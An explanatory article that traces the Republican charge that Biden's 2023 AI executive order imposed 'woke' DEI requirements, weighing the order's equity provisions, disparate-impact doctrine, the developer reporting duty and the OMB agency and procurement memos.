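# The charge that Biden's AI executive order imposed "woke" DEI requirements

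## The 2023 order and the charge against it

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main statement of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. It covered subjects from the testing of dangerous models to civil service hiring, and included passages on equity and civil rights. Republicans came to describe it as a way of forcing left-wing, or "woke", ideas on a new technology. In their 2024 platform they promised to repeal it, partly for that reason, and Trump repeated the charge more bluntly in July 2025.

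An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its authority comes from the Constitution or an existing statute. Departments and agencies have to obey it, but private companies have to only where a statute lets the president command them. A later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden addressed most of his order to the government. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the order "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector". The main exception required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Defense One (2024) reported that Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry.

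*Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with eight "guiding principles and priorities": safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Eight working sections then cover the same subjects in the same order, so equity and civil rights have both a principle, section 2(d), and their own section, section 7. Biden told agencies to adhere to the principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and he excluded independent regulatory agencies from the order's definition of "agency". *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* (Jipping and Malcolm, 2025), a conservative commentary, puts the order's length at 36 pages of the Federal Register.

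Critics and supporters use "woke" and "DEI" differently. "Woke" began in African American speech as a word for staying alert to racial injustice, and people who use it approvingly still mean roughly that. Critics use it for progressive beliefs about race, sex and gender that they regard as dogma, and for the habit of enforcing them. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters use the term for policies that widen the representation and fair treatment of disadvantaged groups, while critics use it for preferences by group and the ideology they see behind them. Trump adopted the critics' sense in a July 2025 order. *AI Meets DEI* (2026), from the Advancing DEI Initiative, quotes the order as saying that DEI in AI includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Readers could therefore disagree about whether a rule against biased hiring software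 is DEI or ordinary anti-discrimination policy.

### How the charge developed

Critics were using the phrase "woke AI" against Biden eight months before he signed the 2023 AI order. They were attacking his equity order, *Executive Order 14091* (2023), in which he told agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity". On 21 February 2023 Christopher Rufo, a Manhattan Institute fellow known for his campaign against critical race theory, wrote that this order had "a special mandate for woke AI", in a post that the conservative blog Power Line reproduced. Fox News (2023) collected similar reactions, including one from Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute, who saw a threat to "any social media or artificial intelligence company that isn't completely woke".

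Carl's version went well beyond the sentence that provoked it, which covered AI "in the Federal Government". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that welcomed the sentence, also read it as a duty on agencies, and its *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity and Imposing Equity Principles* (2023) calls the obligations "bold". The sentence was a mandate, as both supporters and critics said, but it concerned the government's own systems and appeared in the equity order, not the AI order. Biden cited the equity order in section 2(d) of the AI order, and that citation is the clearest link between Rufo's complaint and the later one.

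Trump himself first attacked the 2023 order over surveillance and censorship. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023 (CNN, 2023), he promised to cancel the order and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). He linked the promise to a claim about Biden's Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas. According to The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*, Trump told the crowd that Mayorkas had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against citizens for political speech. In the passage that these outlets quoted, Trump did not mention race, equity or DEI.

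The ideological complaint had returned by April 2024, when an opinion piece in The Federalist, *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, blamed a coalition of left-wing groups and effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with one wing that worries about AI catastrophe. The piece tied the order to what AI systems produce, offering Google's Gemini model as proof of "unprecedented political censorship of AI". It cited a Google paper on Gemini that, by its account, mentioned Biden's order as outlining the standards behind the company's "Responsible AI" team. The piece alleges "informal pressure" from the executive branch rather than a legal requirement, a weaker claim that is also harder to test.

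The Republican Party (2024) released its platform on 8 July and adopted it at the national convention on 15 July. The party promised to repeal a "dangerous" order which, it said, held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The AI passage ends there, without naming a provision of the order or using the words "woke" or "DEI", although elsewhere in the platform the party promised to "Stop Woke and Weaponized Government". With the words "imposes" and "development", the party did assert that the order used compulsion, and that this applied to the making of AI rather than to the government's use of it.

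The drafters never said which ideas they meant, so readers interpreted the phrase in their own ways. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the pledge in a statement to TIME and mentioned only burdens on small businesses and competition with China. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, replied as though the party had called national security safeguards "radical liberal ideas". The Trump campaign did not answer TIME's request for comment.

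### What Senator Cruz added

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, supplied much of the missing detail piecemeal over the summer of 2024. Not all of it concerned the same part of the order.

In a letter of 1 July to the Commerce secretary, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz counted more than 100 tasks for agencies and cited two provisions, the reporting duty on companies in section 4.2(a) and the equity principle in section 2(d). He quoted only the words "rigorous regulation" from the equity principle and left out its language on equity. He also dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as "an alarmist phrase" meant to justify the policing of algorithms, but he was writing about the White House science office's agenda in 2022, before the order existed.

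He was more direct at a hearing on AI and privacy later that month. In prepared remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee posted, he said that talk of stopping "bias", "misinformation" or "discrimination" in AI systems was "code for 'speech police'". He objected to a privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, because he thought it would strengthen "DEI 'speech police' efforts underway at the Biden White House", about as close as he came that summer to Trump's later wording. In the same remarks he called the administration's best practices and guidance "supposedly-optional". He did not believe they would stay voluntary in practice, which was his answer to the obvious defence that much of what agencies produced under the order was voluntary.

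Cruz also tried to legislate. On 31 July the committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law. Axios, in *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024), described a Cruz amendment that would have placed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations contained in the order. It would also have barred agencies from anything to do with the concept that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". The newsletter Transformer reported that the committee adopted an amendment requiring the president to prohibit federal guidance saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". This was the most concrete form of the ideological charge, since it identified specific content to be kept out of federal guidance. Cruz lost other votes that day, on amendments that would have weakened the order, according to MeriTalk, a news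 site on government technology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that the committee then approved the amended bill by voice vote, but Congress never enacted it. A later opinion column in The Blaze, *Trump's AI vision*, presented the Cruz amendment as a model for dismantling "DEI and equity-based standards" in federal AI policy.

The word "woke" appeared in a letter that Cruz sent on 13 September to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had helped the White House with the order. He wrote that companies building powerful models must report how well their AI "conforms with NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical guidance. No other Republican statement of 2024 described here so plainly combines an ideology, a duty and a developer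 who bears it. For support Cruz cited sections 4.1, 4.2 and 4.4, which are all in the part of the order on safety and security. He did not cite section 7, on civil rights, or explain what made the standards woke. He came closest to explaining at the July session, where, MeriTalk reported, he objected that NIST's risk framework for generative AI listed "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal and systemic biases" among the dangers. Most of the RAND letter concerns censorship and the influence of large AI companies.

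### Revocation and the July 2025 speech

Trump kept his promise on his first day, revoking the order through Executive Order 14148. The legal database page Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that Biden's AI order is item (ggg) of a long list in that order. In the opening section, Trump blamed the previous administration for bringing DEI into federal institutions and complained about the border and climate policy. He gave these reasons for the list as a whole and none specific to AI.

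Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but did not name any passage of Biden's order that had produced such bias. Its operative sections, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed three White House advisers to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

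Trump presented the action plan at a summit in Washington on 23 July 2025. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) places the speech at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium at 5:21 p.m. Trump said that one of Biden's worst orders had turned "toxic diversity, equity and inclusion ideology" into "a guiding principle of American AI development". The line has circulated since, and Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, confirms it. A few sentences later he called the order "Joe Biden's order on woke AI". He then signed his own order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

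Biden did use the words "guiding principle" for his eight principles, one of which was equity and civil rights. Whether that principle governed "American AI development" or the conduct of federal agencies is a separate question. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts Trump's line about DEI with the 2023 order's warning that careless use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and treats the two as opposite views of the same passages. Just before the DEI line in the transcript, Trump complained that companies "have to hire lots of woke people". He was talking about subsidies for chip factories, which came from a different programme, but a listener could think he was describing the AI order.

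Trump's case against the order changed over twenty months. In Iowa he objected to censorship, and the platform later referred to unnamed left-wing ideas. He did not name DEI as the order's guiding principle until six months after he revoked it. The 2025 wording is therefore a poor guide to what Republicans objected to in 2023, although the change does not make the last version false, since the order's text had stayed the same.

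### The objection about presidential power

Some critics objected that Biden had bypassed Congress, a complaint that did not depend on the order's mentions of equity. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised Biden's use of "so much unilateral authority over AI policy" when he responded to the platform pledge in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. He thought the order had politicised the subject and derailed a bipartisan effort in Congress. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he added that the White House should not have tried to "make AI laws by executive decree". Cruz had made the same point in his July letter, where he wrote of "novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law".

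This objection is strongest against Biden's use of a 1950 statute, not written with AI in mind, to impose requirements on private companies. It is weaker against his instructions to agencies, which presidents of both parties routinely issue. Thierer kept this objection separate from the ideological charge. On the latter, he told The Washington Times in November 2024 that he expected Republicans to resist "woke AI", by which he meant putting DEI first in technology policy.

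### Four claims in one

With the overreach objection set aside, the charge that Biden's order imposed woke requirements on AI comes apart into four claims:

1. The content was DEI. This turns on the wording of section 2(d), section 7 and the equity order that Biden cited, and on which meaning of DEI the reader has in mind.
2. It was a requirement. Rufo's "mandate" and the platform's "imposes" both assert this, and Cruz's doubts about "supposedly-optional" guidance are an attempt to extend it to documents that were voluntary on paper.
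3. It fell on the people who build AI. Cruz said so outright in the RAND letter, and Trump implied it when he spoke of "American AI development".
4. It made the output of AI systems woke. The Federalist's author argued this from Gemini, and Trump suggested it in July 2025 when he said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

None of the four follows from another. For example, Biden could have imposed an equity rule on agencies' own software without placing any requirement on private developers, and a company could train a chatbot to give progressive answers with no order in force.

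## Whether the order's equity and civil rights passages amount to DEI

The case for calling the order's content DEI starts with section 2(d), the fourth of Biden's eight principles and the basis for Trump's "guiding principle" remark. Biden required in its first sentence, as published in the Federal Register, that AI policies be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". He also said he would not accept uses of AI that harm people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and that AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

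Critics can fairly point to that wording. "Advancing equity" was the stock phrase of Biden's racial equity programme, and in the same paragraph he cited the equity order as something to build on. But most of the passage is about civil rights enforcement, and the standard he set was narrower than the opening suggests. He wanted to ensure that AI "complies with all Federal laws" and to hold "those developing and deploying AI" to standards against "unlawful discrimination and abuse". Brookings read the passage as a call for accountability for unlawful discrimination, particularly in the government's own use of AI.

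### How Biden defined equity

The AI order defines many terms, including "floating-point operation", but not equity or algorithmic discrimination. The equity order defines both. It describes equity as treating everyone consistently and "in a fair, just, and impartial manner", expressly including members of communities that have often gone without such treatment. Its examples include Black, Latino and Native American people, religious minorities, women and girls, LGBTQI+ people, people with disabilities, rural residents and people in persistent poverty. Taken literally, this definition calls for equal treatment, which most opponents of DEI also say they want.

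Elsewhere in the equity order he used the word more loosely. He told each major agency to set up an equity team to ensure that the agency was "delivering equitable outcomes", and he wrote of "redressing unfair disparities". He set a goal of spending 15 percent of federal procurement dollars in fiscal year 2025 with small businesses owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. He also praised his earlier order on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the federal workforce. Equal treatment and equal outcomes are different aims, and Biden never said which should take priority when they conflict. These passages support critics who distrust the formal definition.

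Under the same order, algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people by race, sex (including gender identity and sexual orientation), religion, age, disability, veteran status or another legally protected trait. The definition protects people of every race and sex, so it would cover a résumé screener that marked down white men because of their race and sex. Most of the later argument concerns the words "unjustified" and "impacts". "Unjustified" allows for a tool that produces unequal results for a good reason, and "impacts" extends the term beyond deliberate bias to unintended results.

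### What section 7 told agencies to do

Section 7, titled "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", covers criminal justice, public benefits and the wider economy. Officials must do what the section says they "shall" do, but they can decide whether to do what they are only "encouraged" to do.

| Part | Who | Verb | Task and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall | Support agencies in enforcing existing civil rights laws where AI is involved |
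| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall | Report to the president on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons, to promote "equitable treatment" |
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | shall consider | Guidance and training for state and local investigators and prosecutors on discrimination by automated systems |
| Public benefits | Agencies generally | shall | Use their civil rights offices against "unlawful discrimination and other harms" from AI in federal programmes |
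| Public benefits | Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture | shall | A plan and guidance on state and local benefit software, including analysis of "equitable outcomes" |
| Hiring | Secretary of Labor | shall | Guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring with AI |
| Housing and credit | Heads of the federal housing finance and consumer finance regulators | encouraged to consider | Requiring firms to check lending models for "bias or disparities" |
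| Housing and credit | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | shall | Guidance on tenant screening and advertising under existing statutes |

Most of these tasks concerned conduct that federal law already prohibited. The criminal justice part was mainly a request for information and did not require any police department to change its software. Biden gave the Attorney General a year to report on the use of AI in bail and parole decisions, police surveillance, crime forecasting, forensic analysis and other areas, and to identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate.

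The benefits part goes further. If a state used software to decide who receives food assistance, the Agriculture Department's guidance had to help it "maximize program access for eligible recipients", give applicants an appeal to a human reviewer, let auditors examine the logic behind a decision, and make it possible to analyse whether the software achieved "equitable outcomes". Biden left that phrase undefined here too. It could mean that eligible people receive their benefits at the same rate whatever group they belong to, which is a test of accuracy. It could also mean similar approval rates across groups regardless of eligibility, which is much closer to what critics call DEI. The neighbouring items, on eligible recipients, unjust denials and appeals, favour the first reading, and Biden asked only for an analysis and set no numerical target. Even so, this is the best support in section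 7 for the charge, because the requirement is binding and concerns outcomes.

Because the order did not bind independent regulators, Biden could only encourage the two that oversee housing finance and consumer credit to seek checks for "bias or disparities" in lending. That phrase covers more than illegal conduct, since a gap in loan approvals between two groups is not unlawful in itself. However, he tied the checks to ensuring "compliance with Federal law", and a lender that never looks for disparities cannot tell whether it has an unlawful one. He also encouraged the federal board that sets accessibility standards to consult the public and give advice on AI that analyzes gaze or gait, which can misjudge people with disabilities.

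### The passages closest to DEI in the ordinary sense

The closest matches to DEI as its supporters use the term are outside section 7, and most concern people rather than software.

The most literal DEI passage is section 10.2(b)(ii), on hiring AI specialists into government. Biden told a task force to circulate best practices for attracting and keeping them, "including diversity, inclusion, and accessibility best practices". In section 5.2(e)(iii) he told the health secretary to speed up grants from an existing National Institutes of Health programme, the consortium "to Advance Health Equity and Researcher Diversity". Section 6(c) opens with the aim of fostering "a diverse AI-ready workforce", but Biden then only told the National Science Foundation to prioritise AI education and training within existing programmes. He wanted government AI recruits to include people "from underserved communities",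 and he asked for mentorship programmes to draw workers from such communities into the semiconductor industry. He also gave the director of the White House Gender Policy Council a seat on the new White House AI Council, one of 28 named members besides the chair.

Almost anyone would call these measures DEI, or close to it. They are also a minor part of a long order, and none of them concerns what an AI system produces.

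Section 8(b)(i)(C) does bear on how people build AI. Biden told a health department task force to write a strategic plan, "possibly including regulatory action", and to identify guidance on several subjects, including the "incorporation of equity principles in AI-enabled technologies" used in health and human services. He described this as using data broken down by population, building new models on representative data sets, and monitoring models for discrimination and bias. There is a technical reason for this in medicine, since a diagnostic model trained on few patients from one group may be less accurate for that group. Still, the passage applies the language of equity to the design of AI, and it would support Trump's argument better than the lines about hiring.

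The phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" does not appear in the body of the order, but it does appear in the subject index that the Federal Register office attached, where one of the 40 headings is "Diversity, equity, and inclusion, improvement efforts". Government indexers working under Biden evidently thought the label fitted some of the contents. The heading doesn't show which passages they had in mind or how much weight they gave them. Nor does having a heading make a topic central to the order, since the index also has one for the Library of Congress.

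Trump's early use of the term would support either answer. On 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked the AI order, he signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (White House, 2025), in which he described DEI as "race- and sex-based preferences". Biden did not tell anyone in Section 7 to favour one group over another, so that section does not fit the description. But in the same document Trump also told the budget office to terminate mandates for "equity", "advancing equity" and the like, and the wording of Section 2(d) is enough to bring it under that instruction.

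### Disparate impact

A deeper disagreement concerns what counts as discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule or tool that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it gives one protected group markedly worse results than another without good reason. The word "impacts" in the equity order's definition reflects this idea, and Biden named it explicitly in the 2023 order when he listed minimum practices for agencies' own AI.

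Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women, and it passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, published a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. Under this guideline, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.80.

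Under the guideline, a smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. If six of ten men and four of ten women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

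Nor does a low ratio settle the case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine as the EEOC has applied it, sets out the three steps that follow under Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964:

1. The rejected applicants must show that a particular practice, here the software, causes the disparity.
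2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The software might reward an unbroken work history, and more of the women than the men might have taken time out to raise children. If people with unbroken histories do the job better, the employer has a defence and can keep the tool despite its ratio of 0.67. If work history does not predict performance, the employer loses at the second step. And if another product predicts performance just as well but passes 52 women, the employer will struggle to justify refusing to switch.

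The disparate impact doctrine predates Biden's presidency by decades. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), published on 18 May, five months before the AI order, explained how those existing rules might apply to AI hiring tools.

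The legal basis for disparate-impact claims is less consistent outside employment. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in housing in 2015. But Title VI, which covers state agencies and others that receive federal money, prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the rule against disparate impact for them existed only in agency regulations. The reply that Biden was merely enforcing existing law is therefore stronger for his instructions on hiring and housing than for the "equitable outcomes" he wanted states to examine in benefit programmes.

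### The argument that impact tests lead to group balancing

In *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, O'Neil (2026) treats the Justice Department's attack on the disparate impact doctrine as an attack on DEI. Anyone who shares that view will count much of section 7 as DEI, because "unlawful discrimination" included disparate impact in 2023. They would also have to count the 1971 ruling and the 1991 statute as DEI.

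In support of this view, the Office of Legal Counsel contends that almost any job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will be tempted to balance its results by group. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the disparate-impact doctrine places "a racial thumb on the scales". The same worry applies to software, perhaps with more force. A designer who sees a ratio of 0.67 can adjust the model and rerun it until the ratio passes 0.80. That is far easier than rewriting a written exam and may be cheaper than proving that the original model was job-related.

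In April 2025 Trump made this argument official policy. The White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) states that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to "engage in racial balancing". Trump set out to eliminate the use of this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, and ordered a review of pending cases. Trump's order does not mention AI, but it covers hiring and lending decisions whether a person or a program makes them.

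Defenders of the doctrine reply that Trump misdescribed it when he wrote of a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that plaintiffs must show a substantial disparity, that employers acting in good faith can usually justify their practices, and that Title VII bans quotas. The coalition adds that quotas make no sense for many AI tools, such as one that values a house or estimates a patient's risk of cancer, because a better result for one person takes nothing from another.

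*Ricci* supports both sides. New Haven lost because it had no strong basis for thinking the exam unlawful, and the Court held that discarding the results discriminated against the firefighters who had passed. Balancing by race to avoid a lawsuit was therefore already illegal in such circumstances when Biden signed his order. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes the holding but replies that the city felt the pressure anyway, which is a fair point about how cautious institutions behave.

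The two sides disagree most sharply over a designer who removes an input that does not predict performance, such as the unbroken work history in the example, because it screens out more women. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights sees this as removing an indefensible source of bias and treating every applicant by the same rule. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even neutral changes as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance, and it cites a ruling that extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex. The critics' case is persuasive against tuning a model to hit a ratio but much weaker against dropping such an input, since the tool predicts performance just as well without it.

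The Trump administration has since acted on its view. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, which the Justice Department said would help to implement the April order. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission then abandoned disparate-impact cases as well. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

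Under the June opinion, the employer in the example would need to show only that its software was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a ratio of 0.67 would rarely lead to liability. But the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so rejected applicants can still sue over a hiring tool even if the federal government will not.

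## What the order required of AI developers and federal agencies

Biden had three ways to influence an AI company. He could command it directly where a statute allowed, have an agency publish advice that the company was free to ignore, or have an agency write terms into a contract that the company chose to sign. The order's equity language applied most strictly to federal agencies, and it applied to some vendors through contracts. It had little bearing on the one important command that Biden gave to AI developers.

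### The reporting duty on developers

That command is section 4.2(a), which relies on the Defense Production Act. In the Federal Register text, Biden gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". He defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they secured them, and the model's results in red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or misbehave.

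Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Even at full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Only a few companies could train a model that large.

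In section 4.2(a), Biden set no equity standard and did not mention bias or discrimination. But critics have one good argument from the text. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST", and in section 3(d) Biden defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST could therefore have included bias tests in its guidance, and companies would have had to report the results. Cruz may have had this in mind when he told RAND that companies must report how well their AI conformed to NIST's "woke" standards.

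The argument is about how officials could have used the order, but they never used it that way. Until NIST issued its guidance, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, self-replication, and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". The last phrase is vague enough to cover political persuasion, but nothing on the list concerns discrimination. In July 2024 NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidance for the models covered by this requirement. The draft dealt with deliberate misuse, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and NIST had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

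Cruz's word "conforms" also overstates the requirement. A company had to report its test results and describe what it had done to improve them, but section 4.2(a) set no passing score and gave Commerce no power to block a model that did badly. If Commerce had asked for bias scores, a company might still have adjusted a model because it knew officials would read them, which is the sort of informal pressure The Federalist's author alleged.

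The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce was already using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from developers above the threshold. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order four months later.

### The duties on agencies

Section 4(b) of the equity order made equity a binding duty for federal agencies. Rufo called this sentence on federal AI a mandate for woke AI. Under section 10.1(b)(i) of Biden's 2023 AI order, each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, whose job included carrying out section 4(b).

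Biden left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding guidance to agencies. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo of 28 March known as M-24-10, required Chief AI Officers to promote "equity and inclusion within the agency's AI governance structures" and to look for uses of AI that would advance "equitable outcomes". Large agencies had to include equity officials on their AI oversight boards. Their AI strategies had to explain how they would encourage "diverse perspectives" and judge whether a use of AI met their "equity goals". A critic can reasonably call these DEI requirements, though they applied to civil servants running the government's own AI.

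The minimum practices had more practical effect. In section 10.1(b)(iv) Biden called for mandatory risk checks on government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including steps against disparate impact and algorithmic discrimination. For AI that affects rights, OMB turned this part into four tasks:

1. Document whether the system uses data on race, age or another protected trait, and whether other data could stand in for it.
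2. Test the system in real-world conditions for significant differences in performance between demographic groups.
3. Mitigate disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that "decrease equity".
4. Stop using the system for decisions if the agency cannot adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination.

Suppose an agency uses software to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and it wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 honest claimants in one racial group and 60 of every 1,000 in another. The agency would have to find out why and reduce the gap. It might discover, for example, that the software treats certain ZIP codes as suspicious. The requirement is equal accuracy for both groups, which gives neither a preference. An official with no interest in DEI would probably want the error fixed.

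Other cases are harder because measures of performance conflict. Suppose the software wrongly flags 20 of the 1,000 honest claimants in each group and catches 80 percent of fraudulent claims in both, but there are 50 fraudulent claims in the first group and 100 in the second. It will flag 60 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 100 in the second, 80 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 67 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second, although it flags honest claimants at the same rate in both. OMB listed accuracy, precision and reliability as examples of performance to compare, but didn't say which should count most when they conflict. An agency could leave this software unchanged, or it could try to make the precision figures more equal, which is what critics of disparate impact fear.

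The phrase "decrease equity" is similarly open to interpretation. OMB took its definition of equity from the equity order, so the phrase formally refers to fair and impartial treatment, but the phrase also extended the duty to mitigate to lawful disparities. The fourth task was narrower and required agencies to stop using a system only because of unlawful discrimination.

These requirements had limits. AI counted as affecting rights only if its output was a main basis for a decision with a significant effect on a particular person or organisation, so a chatbot that helped staff draft emails would not normally qualify. OMB exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems. A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. People affected by a system could generally ask for a human to decide instead, but an agency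 could refuse if it showed that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because it "produces a disparate impact on protected classes".

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. The memo placed no duty on private companies. OMB wrote that it "governs only agencies' own use of AI". OMB encouraged agencies to consider applying the practices to organisations that received federal grants, but did not require them to.

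OMB would have had to issue some guidance of this kind under any president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst 2025) traces the memo to two statutes as well as to Biden's order. Trump signed one of them, the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to issue guidance on several matters, including mitigating bias in government AI. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and so has some interest in defending it, but the statutes predate the order. Biden added the mandatory minimum practices and the emphasis on equity.

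### Terms for companies that sold AI to the government

Section 10.1(b)(viii)(B) came closest to addressing the content of chatbot answers. In it, Biden told OMB to make recommendations to agencies on testing generative AI and on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". These were only recommendations, and they concerned the government's own use of AI.

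At first, in M-24-10, OMB only encouraged agencies to write contracts for generative AI that required safeguards, red-teaming results on the same list of outputs, and compliance with relevant NIST standards. Its second memo, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), was stricter and set out two main kinds of contract terms that bear on the charge.

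For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies had to include contract terms, "where appropriate", requiring vendors to provide the results of tests for algorithmic discrimination, "including demographic and bias testing". OMB also said agencies should require vendors to identify potential biases and ways to address them. A company selling fraud-detection software could therefore have had to report error rates by race or sex to make a sale.

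For general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency, such as a chatbot for all its staff, agencies had to make vendors use best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". Vendors also had to document their testing and red-teaming. OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to make that documentation cover nine categories of risk, including "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization".

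These terms are the best support for the claim that the order's requirements applied to people who build AI. The clause on harmful content does not define "toxic", and a filter for toxic language can easily block lawful opinions that its designers find offensive. A vendor might also prefer to build one version of a chatbot for all its customers, so a federal contract could affect what the public sees. But the clause also covers false content, does not mention equity or race, and lets the vendor design the filters. A company that disliked the terms could decline the sale. OMB correctly noted that the memo itself "does not create rights or obligations for contractors", but the contracts would have created them.

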